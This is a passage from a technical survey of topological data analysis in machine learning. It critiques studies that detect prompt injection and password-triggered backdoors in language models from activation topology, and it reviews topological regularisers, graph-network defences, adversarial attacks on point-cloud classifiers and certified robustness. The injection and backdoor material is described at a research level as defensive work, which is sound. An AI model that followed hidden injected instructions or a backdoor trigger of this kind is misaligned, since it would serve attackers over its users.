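5. Go through the list and drop any number whose correlation with one already kept is above 0.5. For Mistral, between four and nine remain, depending on the layer.
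6. Train a logistic regression on 70 percent of the 128 vectors to tell the two conditions apart, and test it on the rest.

Subsampling is necessary because a Vietoris–Rips diagram of all the activations would take too much computation. Computing the diagram for a subsample of 4,096 activations takes about 37 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Fewer loops at larger scales

For prompt injection, the logistic regression classified every test subsample correctly in all six models and every layer tested. Poisoned activations were usually farther apart, so their H0 deaths came later. They also formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the points spread out.

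The table shows average differences for Mistral 7B. A positive number means the value was higher for poisoned prompts or for the locked state.

| Layer | Injection: loop birth | Injection: persistence | Injection: number of loops | Backdoor: loop birth | Backdoor: persistence | Backdoor: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 | +0.005 | +0.0002 | −27 |
| 8 | +0.03 | +0.0002 | −119 | +0.19 | +0.006 | −14 |
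| 16 | +0.24 | +0.005 | −155 | −0.04 | +0.004 | −11 |
| 24 | +0.57 | +0.01 | −154 | −0.67 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 32 | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 | −14.6 | −0.65 | −9 |

In the last layer, the two attacks have effects of almost the same size on loop births, but in opposite directions. The logistic regression still separated locked from unlocked subsamples perfectly, but it needed different rules in different layers. These results don't support the claim that the same signature appears under both attacks. The signature has exceptions even for prompt injection. Phi-3-mini has more loops for poisoned prompts in its last layer, and in Llama 3 70B the number of loops doesn't change in a consistent direction.

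The mean H0 death was the most informative statistic overall. In *Topological Invariants for Data*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, García-Redondo (2025) reports that it contributed most to the main direction of variation in four of Mistral's five layers, and that the number of loops contributed most in the other. But the mean H0 death is first on the list of 41 statistics, so step 5 always keeps it and drops those that correlate with it, including several H1 statistics. Its high rank therefore partly reflects variation it shares with the dropped statistics.

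Some of the other differences may not be separate findings. Multiplying all distances by 1.1 would raise every birth, death and persistence by 10 percent without changing the shape. The lower entropy of poisoned diagrams could result from their having fewer loops, because N equally long bars have entropy ln N. Losing a fifth of the loops would lower the entropy by 0.22, which matches the gap in Mistral's last layer. The fall in the number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape, since rescaling cannot cause it.

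The meaning of that change is less clear. Fay and colleagues suggest that poisoned activations concentrate their variation in fewer directions. García-Redondo suggests that poisoned activations are spread more evenly, while clean ones lie along clearer directions with empty regions between them, but adds that drawing conclusions would require a more thorough investigation.

### Classifying groups instead of prompts

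The perfect score is for classifying groups of 4,096 prompts, each either all clean or all poisoned. Groups are much easier to classify than single prompts. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 for clean prompts and 0.1 for poisoned ones. The best threshold classifies a single prompt correctly 52 percent of the time. The average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the best threshold classifies a group correctly 99.9 percent of the time.

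The result therefore does not provide a detector for single prompts, nor would it reveal one attack within a large group. If one poisoned prompt joins 4,095 clean ones and lengthens one H0 bar by 10, the mean H0 death rises by about 0.002. A service that receives mostly clean prompts would need to know what share of a group must be poisoned for the diagrams to detect it, which comparing all-clean with all-poisoned groups cannot show.

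A simpler method already works on single prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on how each activation changes when the model reads the document. Its AUC was at least 0.994 in the best layer of each model. The diagrams may still help describe how an attack changes the activations, but they can hardly improve detection on the prompt-injection data.

### Shared activations

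The training and test subsamples for prompt injection overlap heavily. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 from a pool of 31,134 uses each activation about eight times on average. If 45 clean subsamples are in the training set, about 99.8 percent of the activations in a clean test subsample also occur in it. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise new draws from the same two pools, which is easier than recognising new prompts.

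But overlap probably doesn't explain the separation in later layers. In layers 16 and 32 of Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues got perfect classification with 30 subsamples of 100 activations per condition. With so few draws, only about 7 percent of the activations in a test subsample would also be in the training set. The first layer needed at least 500 subsamples, so overlap could matter more there. Splitting the prompts into training and test pools before drawing any subsamples would prevent this overlap in every layer.

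The backdoor activations come from a held-out part of a set of 3,347 questions, which is too few for even one subsample of 4,096 different questions. Either the subsamples were smaller than stated or they contained repeats. An exact repeat adds only an H0 bar of length zero to a Vietoris–Rips diagram.

### Different texts in the two conditions

A more serious concern is that the clean and poisoned prompts contain different documents. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues' description of the test set, the clean documents come from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples usually have several paragraphs. Most of the poisoned documents come from SQuAD, where each example has a single paragraph. A summary table in the same paper lists the sources somewhat differently. The diagrams could therefore differ because of text length or source dataset.

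Abdelnabi and colleagues used long clean documents in the test set to expose classifiers that had learned to flag long prompts. A classifier could learn this shortcut because their training data paired each clean SQuAD paragraph with a longer, poisoned version. Fay and colleagues, however, both trained and tested their logistic regression on subsamples of this test set, so their classifier could learn the difference between the sources.

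The hidden instructions might also spread the points out simply because they are varied. Most of Abdelnabi and colleagues' activations come from a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. Each poisoned prompt adds an instruction from a collection of about 6,250, which makes the possible lists more diverse. The cloud might spread out just as much if users openly made the same additional requests. Comparing the two cases would help show whether the pattern is specific to attacks.

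One of Abdelnabi and colleagues' experiments controls for content much better. Clean and poisoned prompts used the same paragraphs and additional questions, but the question was an instruction in the poisoned version and an ordinary part of the text in the clean one. For Phi-3-mini, a linear classifier of single activations had an AUC of only 0.62 in the first layer and 0.58 in the eighth, but at least 0.989 from the sixteenth onwards. Later layers therefore carry information about whether the text contains an instruction. The diagrams of the unmatched prompts separated perfectly even in the first layer, where much of the difference may come from the texts' differing content. Running the topological analysis on the matched prompts would be a good next test.

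The backdoor comparison needs a similar control, because the password itself changes the prompt. Running the original model on the same prompts with and without the password would show how much of the difference comes from the added text.

Fay and colleagues also compared attacks from LLMail-Inject with clean messages written by a language model. LLMail-Inject was a public competition in which people tried to get hidden instructions past several defences, including the one by Abdelnabi and colleagues.

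| Statistic (Mistral 7B, layer 16) | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| H0 bars | 64 | 50 |
| Median H0 death | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mean H0 death | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median loop birth | 69.4 | 84.9 |

Fay and colleagues conclude that the signature survives attacks designed to evade activation-based defences. But the attack cloud has fewer H0 bars and therefore fewer points, since each point contributes one bar. Smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops, and those loops tend to form at larger scales. The mean H0 death, the most informative statistic in the main experiment, moved in the opposite direction. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack activations that lie very close together, and prefer the median. The comparison needs to be repeated with clouds of equal size.

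### Following neurons between layers

Fay and colleagues' neuron-level analysis gives each prompt its own diagram, as the single-input activation graphs do, but without using the connection weights. It takes one prompt and two layers, and plots each neuron as a point in the plane:

$$p_i = \big(h^{(\ell)}_i(x),\ h^{(\ell+1)}_i(x)\big),$$

where h_i^(ℓ)(x) is the i-th entry of the last token's vector in layer ℓ. Most entries change little between neighbouring layers, so most points lie near the line y = x. Neurons whose activation changes a lot lie farther away. The Vietoris–Rips diagram of the 4,096 points then summarises the pattern.

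They computed these diagrams for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in three models. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had more total H1 persistence in early layers, and poisoned prompts had more from about layer 12. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3-mini, clean prompts had more throughout.

As a control, Fay and colleagues rescaled the activations in each layer to mean 0 and variance 1, then shuffled the neurons' indices. This keeps the values in each layer but breaks the link between a neuron's values in the two layers. After this, the difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared in Mistral, so it depends on how individual neurons change from layer to layer. The difference also weakened when the two layers were ten apart. But shuffling does not control for the documents' source or length, because either could affect how neurons change between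 layers.

Fay and colleagues propose finding the most informative layers without labels by looking for those where a statistic varies most across all prompts. For total H1 persistence, the rank correlation between this variance and the clean–poisoned difference was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Part of this correlation is automatic, because if half of the prompts are poisoned and the two class means differ by δ, that difference alone adds δ²/4 to the variance. If only 1 percent are poisoned, it adds about δ²/100, so the method could easily miss the relevant layers.

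### What stability contributes

The stability theorem covers small errors in the activations, such as those from storing them at lower precision. If every activation moves by at most δ, the diagram moves by at most 2δ in bottleneck distance. The sorted H0 deaths also change by at most 2δ each, and so does their mean. The number of loops and other counts of bars have no such bound.

Stability also helps to analyse sampling error. Cao and Monod average the diagrams of many subsamples by pooling their points and giving each diagram equal weight. They split the distance between this average and the full dataset's diagram into a variance, which shrinks with more subsamples, and a bias, which depends on subsample size. For example, a subsample is sparser than the full dataset, so its H0 bars tend to be longer, and averaging more subsamples does not correct this. The convergence rates rely on the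 Wasserstein bound for point clouds, whose constant grows quickly with the number of points, so these rates give no useful numerical error for 4,096 activations.

Fay and colleagues instead measured how much the statistics vary between subsamples, and found that 64 subsamples were more than enough for 39 of the 41 statistics. This variation measures the error from subsampling a fixed pool of prompts. Estimating how the results would change with new prompts would require collecting new prompts, or at least resampling the original ones before forming the subsamples.

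None of these bounds limits how far an attacker can move an activation by changing the text, because the theorems start from the activations. Adding one sentence may move the last token's vector a long way.

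## Adding a topological penalty during training

The last two sections used diagrams to examine networks that someone had already trained. A diagram can also take part in the training. The usual loss measures how badly a classifier fits its training labels, and a topological penalty adds a term that grows with some unwanted feature of the classifier's shape:

$$L(w) = \sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n,w),t_n\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{topo}}(w).$$

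Here w stands for the classifier's parameters, t_n is the label of the training input x_n, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Scoring the pieces of a decision boundary

*A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) penalises decision boundaries with too many components. It treats a two-class classifier as a function f on a box of possible inputs, positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary is the set where f = 0. An overfitted classifier may create a small separate region around a few mislabelled training points, and each such region adds a component to the boundary.

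Chen and colleagues define the robustness of a component c as the smallest change to f that removes it:

$$\rho(c) = \min_{\hat f}\ \max_x |f(x)-\hat f(x)|,$$

where f̂ ranges over functions whose boundary lacks c. They prove that each component corresponds to a pair of critical points p and q (a minimum and a saddle, for example) with

$$\rho(c) = \min\{|f(p)|,\,|f(q)|\}.$$

In one of their examples, an island of the negative class has a lowest value of −0.55, and the lowest pass between it and the main negative region has height 0.21. Raising the whole island above zero requires changing the classifier's function by 0.55, but cutting a channel through the pass requires a change of only 0.21, so ρ = 0.21.

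The penalty is the sum of ρ(c)² over all components except the most robust one. Its gradient is larger for the more robust of these components, so it doesn't specifically target weak ones. Weak components disappear first only because their ρ(c) starts closer to zero. If a class really consists of two separate clusters, the penalty penalizes the correct boundary.

To find the pairs, Chen and colleagues run the H0 algorithm on a graph of sample inputs, once for f and once for −f. They keep the pairs with birth below zero and death above zero, and add the pair formed by the global minimum and maximum. For two-dimensional data, the graph is a grid of 300 by 300 points. In higher dimensions, where a grid is impractical, they connect each training point to its three nearest neighbours, so they don't count islands that contain no training point.

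### A spurious dip on a line

Suppose the right answer is negative below 2 and positive above it, and f joins these values with straight lines:

| x | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −2 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.25 |

The function crosses zero at 2, as it should, but also at 3.8 and 4.2. The boundary of a classifier on a line is a set of points, so the dip around 4 adds two components to the boundary.

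For f, a component starts at −0.25 and merges at 1, and for −f, a component starts at −1 and merges at 0.25. Both pairs have robustness 0.25. The penalty excludes a third pair, formed by the global minimum and maximum, which has robustness 2. So the penalty is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

Both terms depend only on f(4), so the penalty is 2f(4)² and its derivative is 4f(4), which is −1 at f(4) = −0.25. If we could adjust the values of f directly, a gradient step of size 0.1 would raise f(4) from −0.25 to −0.15, and the next step would raise it to −0.09. Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining depth, so the penalty alone never fully removes the dip.

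The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that sums min{|b|, |d|} without squaring. Applied to f alone, it has derivative −1 with respect to f(4) until the dip is gone, so the same step size takes f(4) to −0.15, −0.05 and then 0.05. In real training, a training point with a negative label inside the dip would push f down there, and the outcome would depend on λ.

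### Differentiating through a diagram

The same method works for any loss that depends smoothly on births and deaths. As in Skraba and Turner's proof, a small change usually leaves the order and pairing of the simplices unchanged, so each birth or death changes exactly as fast as the entry value of its simplex. For the boundary penalty, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_c 2f(p_c^*,w)\,\nabla_w f(p_c^*,w),$$

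where p_c* is whichever of the component's two critical points has the value closer to zero. For a Vietoris–Rips diagram, a death might be the distance between data points x_i and x_j. Its gradient moves those two points directly apart and leaves all the others where they are.

When two simplices swap order, the pairs can change and the gradient can jump. The loss stays continuous because the sup-norm stability theorem makes it Lipschitz for the usual choices of filtration and penalty. A Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so training rarely lands on a point without a gradient. Carrière and colleagues trace the first gradients of this kind to work by Gameiro, Hiraoka and Obayashi in 2016. They also give conditions under which gradient descent approaches a critical point of the loss, but these don't guarantee that the solution is good or that convergence is fast.

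The main difficulty is that each point of the diagram affects at most two entry values, so most of the data get no gradient. Carrière and colleagues tested several remedies on 100 points near a circle and one outlier near its centre, using a loss that rewards a long-lived loop. Twenty ordinary gradient steps took 0.55 seconds but moved only a few points at a time. A "big-step" method, which also moves the simplices between a diagram point and its target, came close to the best arrangement in fewer than 10 steps, but 20 steps took 62 seconds. Extending the ordinary gradient smoothly to nearby points took 0.64 seconds and moved many more points per step.

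Attackers can use these gradients too. *Topo-ADV* (2026) optimises persistent homology as part of an attack on classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. Such an attack changes the points themselves, whereas the attack on PersLay edited diagrams.

### Gains in accuracy

Chen and colleagues added their penalty to kernel logistic regression, which places a weighted Gaussian bump on each training point and turns the sum into a probability. The baseline is the same classifier with an ordinary penalty on its weights. The table gives error rates in percent for six of their 14 datasets.

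| Dataset | Examples | Dimensions | Baseline | Topological penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (synthetic) | 1,000 | 2 | 17.80 | 17.60 | 17.90 |
| Moons, 20% label noise | 1,000 | 2 | 19.50 | 19.40 | 19.40 |
| Congress | 435 | 16 | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Molec. | 106 | 57 | 19.10 | 12.62 | 16.32 |
| KIRC (kidney cancer) | 243 | 166 | 31.38 | 26.81 | 28.87 |
| fMRI | 1,092 | 19 | 34.07 | 33.24 | 31.32 |

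The penalty reduced the error on 11 of the 14 datasets, left it unchanged on two and increased it on one. Nine of the 11 gains were smaller than one percentage point. The two larger gains came from small datasets, and the 6.5-point gain on Molec. amounts to about seven examples. The averages printed in the paper overstate the improvement. The paper lists the baseline's average error on synthetic data as 21.63 percent, but the baseline's individual results average 17.16 percent, close to the 16.92 percent for the topological penalty.

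Chen and colleagues report that their method has a bigger advantage on noisy data. This holds against two methods that penalise the geometry of the boundary, whose errors rose to about 30 percent at the highest noise level, but the gain over kernel logistic regression was between 0 and 0.3 points at every noise level. The noise was in the training labels, and no experiment measured accuracy on perturbed test inputs, so the results are evidence about overfitting, not adversarial examples.

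### Two meanings of "robust"

The robustness ρ(c) measures how much the function f must change to remove part of the boundary, which is a vertical distance on a graph of f. Adversarial robustness measures how far an input must move to cross the boundary, which is a horizontal distance on the same graph.

A steep function can have much of the first and little of the second. Suppose f now stays at 1 from 3 to 3.98, drops to −1 at 4, and returns to 1 at 4.02.

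| Dip | Steepest slope near it | ρ | An input with score 1 | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.25 | 0.25 | x = 3 | 0.8 |
| narrow | 100 | 1 | x = 3.98 | 0.01 |

By Chen and colleagues' definition, the boundary around the narrow dip is four times as robust, but an attacker has to move an input with the same score only an eightieth as far. The penalty would strongly discourage this dip if the graph had a point inside it. A graph of training points probably wouldn't have one there, in which case the penalty would be zero.

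A bound on the slope of f connects its scores to distances in input space. If f has Lipschitz constant K, the margin formula for a fixed threshold certifies a radius of |f(x)|/K, so a score of 1 guarantees 0.8 when K = 1.25 but only 0.01 when K = 100. The bound also rules out deep, narrow dips, because any input where f = −ρ must be at least ρ/K from the boundary. The slope of Chen and colleagues' classifier is easy to bound. For Gaussian bumps of width σ with weights w_n, it is at most about 0.15·Σ|w_n|/σ. Penalising this quantity would limit the slope directly, without the need to compute homology.

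Removing a component can even make some inputs less robust. In the example with the island, the smallest change that does so cuts a channel through the pass at 0.21. This removes one component from the boundary, but inputs in the channel switch to the negative class, and inputs beside it end up closer to the boundary.

A classifier can also be vulnerable without having any extra components. Ballester and colleagues note that the usual topological methods cannot detect a protuberance, where a region bulges out to reach an outlier. A long, thin protuberance could come very close to a correctly classified input without adding a component or a loop. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence that each class's region has no holes that would stop a loop from shrinking to a point. If that is right, image classifiers can have adversarial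 examples even though their regions are topologically simple.

### Computing the topology of a region exactly

For small networks, one can compute the decision boundary's topology without sample points. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU Neural Networks*, uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra and is linear on each one. The algorithm finds the polyhedra's corners and records whether each neuron's value before the ReLU is positive, negative or zero at each corner. For almost all networks, these signs determine how the polyhedra fit together, and the faces on which the output is zero form the decision boundary. Linear algebra then gives the boundary's homology. The running time is polynomial in the number of hidden neurons but exponential in the input dimension. Masden's example of a trained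 network has three inputs, whereas even a small greyscale image has hundreds.

Goubault and Putot (2026), in the lecture slides *Course 8*, enclose a decision region instead. They split the input space into boxes, try to prove that the network gives a single answer throughout each box, and subdivide the boxes where the proof fails. Comparing the homology of the boxes with that of the training data gives a lower bound on the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the network's region and the data. This bound can prove that the region has the wrong shape, but not that it has the right one.

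### Stabilised graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can change the network's classification by adding or deleting edges. *When Witnesses Defend* (2024) trains such networks with a topological loss that removes features with low persistence, on the expectation that local attacks will produce such features. But adding a single edge can create a very persistent feature. For example, joining the two ends of a 30-node chain creates a loop that lasts from scale 1 to scale 10 in the Vietoris–Rips filtration of shortest-path distances.

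Losic (2025), in *Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks*, penalises changes in the network's output instead. The network has two branches:

1. A Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), a standard design, reads the nodes and edges.
2. The other branch reads persistence images of the H0 and H1 Vietoris–Rips diagrams, 10 by 10 pixels each, computed from shortest-path distances.
3. The final layers combine the two and produce the class scores.

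For each training graph, Losic also computes the persistence images I′ of a randomly altered copy. If s and s′ are the scores with the original images I and with I′, the stability loss is the average of

$$\max\{0,\ \|s-s'\| - K\|I-I'\|\},$$

with an optional term for differences between the predicted probabilities. Training adds 0.3 times this loss to the classification error. The loss is zero when the scores change by at most K times as much as the images.

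Losic claims that this provides mathematical guarantees of robustness to structural changes, but the argument has gaps. The loss encourages a Lipschitz constant of K on sampled pairs but does not guarantee one. It also constrains only the topological branch, because both runs use the original edges in the GIN branch. Finally, adding one edge can change shortest-path distances so much that the sup-norm theorem gives no useful bound. In the 30-node chain, for example, joining the ends reduces the distance between them from 29 to 1.

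Losic clips births and deaths to the range from 0.4 to 1.2, which limits how far each point of the diagram can move. But shortest-path distances are whole numbers, so 1 is the only scale in this range. After clipping, every diagram point is at (0.4, 1), (0.4, 1.2) or (1, 1.2). The 200 pixels therefore depend on only three counts, which are equivalent to the numbers of nodes, components, and loops not filled by triangles.

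The random alterations are probably also too large. The pseudocode adds or removes an edge between each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. With a probability of 5 percent, an average REDDIT-BINARY graph, which has 430 nodes and 498 edges, would gain about 4,600 edges. The images would then differ so much that the stability loss could easily be zero.

Losic tested the network by deleting random edges, 5 percent of them according to the text but 10 percent according to the pseudocode. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the deletions. Two other baselines did worse on the altered graphs than RGCN and Pro-GNN, which are designed for robustness.

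| Dataset | GIN | RGCN | Pro-GNN | Losic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 → 62.5 | 76.8 → 67.3 | 77.2 → 68.4 | 78.9 → 63.2 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 → 69.5 | 75.8 → 72.3 | 76.3 → 73.1 | 77.1 → 73.5 |
| ENZYMES | 59.5 → 34.8 | 32.4 → 31.2 | 32.9 → 31.8 | 31.7 → 35.8 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 → 72.2 | 77.4 → 74.2 | 77.9 → 74.8 | 78.6 → 75.9 |
| COLLAB | 80.2 → 77.4 | 82.6 → 80.1 | 83.1 → 80.9 | 81.4 → 80.3 |
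| REDDIT-BINARY | 92.4 → 84.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 | 89.1 → 87.2 | 89.0 → 89.0 |

Losic's network has the highest accuracy after the deletions on four of the six datasets, but most of its leads are small and come from a single split of the data. On PROTEINS, 0.4 points is about one test graph, and the rise on ENZYMES is five graphs out of 120. On MUTAG, the network's accuracy falls by 15.7 points, to below that of both robust baselines.

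The comparison may also be unfair. In the pseudocode, the test deletes edges from the GIN branch's input but keeps the persistence images of the original graph. The network would then have information about the intact graph that the baselines lack, which could explain part of the zero drop on REDDIT-BINARY. Repeating the test with images recomputed after each deletion would show whether it does.

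The paper calls the test graphs "adversarially noisy", but their edges were deleted at random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones. The pseudocode's "certified radius" doesn't cover an attacker either, because it is the gap between the two highest class probabilities divided by K times the change in the images under one random alteration. Losic calls the result a proxy and acknowledges that it needs refinement.

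## Testing a claim that topology improves robustness

Losic's network scored well after random edge deletions, but random deletions don't test how it would perform against an attacker. Six questions help to judge a claim that topology improves robustness.

1. What can the attacker change, and which distance limits the change? The attack on PersLay edited diagrams directly, so its success tells us little about changes to point clouds. Turkeš and colleagues point out that stability theorems cover small changes to the filtration, not necessarily small changes to the data. *PHINN* (2026), a method for generating rare events in time series, certifies that long-lived points in an input's diagram survive bounded noise, but this certificate does not cover the generator's output.

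2. Is the figure an upper or a lower bound on robust accuracy? Attacks give upper bounds and certificates give lower ones, provided the certificate's code is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe flaws that Tobler and others found in the code of one certifier, GloRo. In one demonstration it certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius. Attacking inside the certified radius is a useful check, because a single success refutes the certificate.

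3. Did the attacker know about the topological component? Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, recall three defences based on random transformations whose accuracy fell to nearly zero once attackers averaged over the randomness. *PHINN* includes a topological detector that catches 84 percent of one kind of attack, with no guarantee against attackers who know how it works.

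4. Would a simple method without topology do as well? On small networks, raw edge weights competed well with established attack detectors without any diagram. Both methods also need the same amount of tuning. Majhi and colleagues report that the choice of filtration can change accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points, so searching over filtrations could by itself produce a gain.

5. What does the certified distance mean in input units? The radius of 1 that Agerberg and colleagues report on ORBIT5K, for example, is only 0.001 in the filtration's units.

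6. How much computation does the method need? A network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify a prediction in a single run, but a classifier of diagrams must compute the diagram first. For a cloud of 1,024 points, a Vietoris–Rips filtration can contain 178 million triangles. The cost also affects testing, since a gradient attack has to recompute the diagram at every step. A slow method may look robust only because nobody could afford a thorough attack.

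### A defence against weak attacks

Kumar and colleagues' own defence shows why the undefended score matters. It cleans an image before classification with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. They train the autoencoder to preserve the persistent homology of the training data. A second network, the Reformer, then adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the classifier. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) in percent at the stronger of two attack settings. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters.

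| Images | Attack | No defence | Topological autoencoder only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 96.6 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 4.3 | 48.5 | 75.2 |
| EMNIST | PGD | 72.7 | 86.8 | 83.8 |
| EMNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 33.9 | 27.7 | 68.8 |

The PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by at most 0.01, although 0.3 is a common limit for this dataset. The attack barely affected the undefended classifier, so a score of 97.6 percent is no evidence of a good defence.

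The gains against the Carlini–Wagner attack are large, but topology may not be the reason. On EMNIST, the topological autoencoder alone made the score worse, and the score improved only with the later parts. Replacing the topological autoencoder with an ordinary one would show what the topological training adds, but the comparison doesn't include that version. Kumar and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account and are a better test than the attacks in the table.

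### Attacking a classifier of topological features

Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier that uses only topological features. Their layer computes persistence diagrams and passes gradients back to the input, so the attacker had full access to the topological component.

The classifier had to recognise MNIST digits. Diagrams of the pixel values alone do not distinguish the digits well enough, so Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues multiplied each image by functions of position, such as the horizontal coordinate, for eight directions in all. They summarised each resulting diagram by the sums

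$$\sum_i |d_i-b_i|^p\Big(\frac{b_i+d_i}{2}\Big)^q, \qquad p,q = 0,\dots,4.$$

Combining eight directions, H0 and H1, and 25 choices of p and q gives 400 features. The classifier was 80 to 85 percent accurate.

They then altered 1,000 images, trying to get each one classified as a different, randomly chosen class. The attack succeeded every time on a convolutional network and on a plain fully connected network, but only 25.2 percent of the time on the topological classifier. In one successful case, opening two one-pixel holes in a 4 changed the prediction to an 8.

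This is good evidence that the same kind of attack was less effective against the topological classifier, but the true difference in robustness could be much smaller. An attack that targets one particular class can fail even when it would be easy to cause some other error. The gradients may also have been of little use to the attack, because they reach very few pixels and the number of points has no useful gradient. A search that doesn't rely on gradients might have succeeded more often.

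The main text gives no limit on how much the attack could change an image. Without one, we can't turn the success rates into robust accuracies, since a large enough change can make any 4 into a genuine 8. The choice of distance also matters, because opening a high-contrast hole takes a large change to one pixel. A limit on the change per pixel would rule that out, but a limit on the number of pixels changed would not.

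The 400 features also have no useful stability guarantee, because the 80 with p = 0 give points near the diagonal full weight. The experiment did not include a classifier with 400 simple non-topological features, such as the total brightness of different strips of the image. Such a classifier might also be harder to attack than a convolutional network. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues conclude that using topological features to make networks more robust "will require additional work".

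### An attack that changes topology on purpose

*Topo-ADV* (April 2026) uses topology to attack two ordinary classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN, which identify an object from the coordinates of points on its surface. The attack is designed to cause a misclassification and change the alpha-filtration diagrams for H0, H1 and H2 while keeping the surface looking similar.

The topological attack succeeded on 99.86 percent of objects for PointNet on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed shapes, and on 100 percent in the other five combinations of network and dataset. But these networks are easy to attack, and ten existing attacks with no topological aim succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time on ModelNet40 and a second dataset, ShapeNet Part. The paper's ablation, which removes parts of the attack, suggests that topology contributed little to the success rate.

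| Aims included (PointNet, ModelNet40) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| misclassification | 99.19% |
| misclassification and topology | 99.09% |
| misclassification, topology and surface shape | 99.86% |

Adding the topological term lowered the attack's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, or two or three of the 2,468 test objects. The ablation omits the most direct test, which would use the misclassification and surface-shape terms without the topological one. The topological term has a weight of 0.001, compared with 10 for misclassification, although the terms may be on different scales. The printed formula also seems to have a sign error. It adds the squared distance between the vectors of the clean and altered diagrams to a loss that the attack minimises, which would keep the diagrams similar.

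*Topo-ADV* keeps the points more evenly spaced than the other attacks do. On a measure of uneven spacing, it scored 0.012 for PointNet on ModelNet40, while the other attacks scored between 0.29 and 0.38. However, the ablation reports only success rates, so this advantage could come from the surface constraints instead. For DGCNN, *Topo-ADV* distorted the curvature more than nine of the ten other attacks did on ModelNet40, and more than all ten did on ShapeNet Part.

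The evidence that the attack changes topology is that persistent entropy shifted by an average of 0.06 for H0, −0.03 for H1 and −1.49 for H2, so the attack mainly affected cavities. But short bars can have a large effect on persistent entropy, and the paper doesn't give the shifts caused by the other attacks or by random noise of the same size. We therefore don't know whether the change in topology was unusual, or whether it helped to cause the errors. Comparing the attack with an equally large one that keeps the diagrams fixed would help to answer the second question.

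PointNet and DGCNN do not compute diagrams, so their failures are not evidence about classifiers that do. The results are also consistent with the stability theorem. The attack could move each point by up to 0.55, so the alpha diagrams, measured in ball radii, could also move by up to 0.55. That is a lot if the objects are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, as is usual for ModelNet40.

The reported Hausdorff distance between the clean and altered clouds was 0.23, so the theorem allows any feature with persistence up to 0.46 to disappear. The average distance from a point to the nearest point of the other cloud, summed over both directions, was only 0.0024. Most points therefore stayed very close to the original cloud, while a few moved far from it. An attack can be small on average and still have a large Hausdorff distance, which is what the theorem uses to bound changes in the diagram.

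Each object took about 8 seconds on average on a laptop, so computing diagrams repeatedly is not much of an obstacle to an attacker for clouds of this size.

### Certified accuracy of ordinary image classifiers

It helps to know what ordinary classifiers can certify before choosing a topological method for its guarantees. For changes to images measured by Euclidean distance, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant as two leading approaches. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

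*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the first approach. Its network consists mainly of rotations and reflections of internal vectors and shifts of image positions. These operations preserve the distance between two inputs, and the remaining steps never increase it, so the whole network has Lipschitz constant 1. The margin then gives the certified radius, as it does for the Stable Rank Network. For Euclidean distance, the radius is M/(√2·K) instead of M/2K, because one score can't fall by the full amount while another rises by the full amount.

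| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and used extra synthetic training images. The ImageNet rows are for two separately trained networks with 2 billion parameters each.

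These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. A Euclidean change of 36/255 could alter one value by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 steps each.

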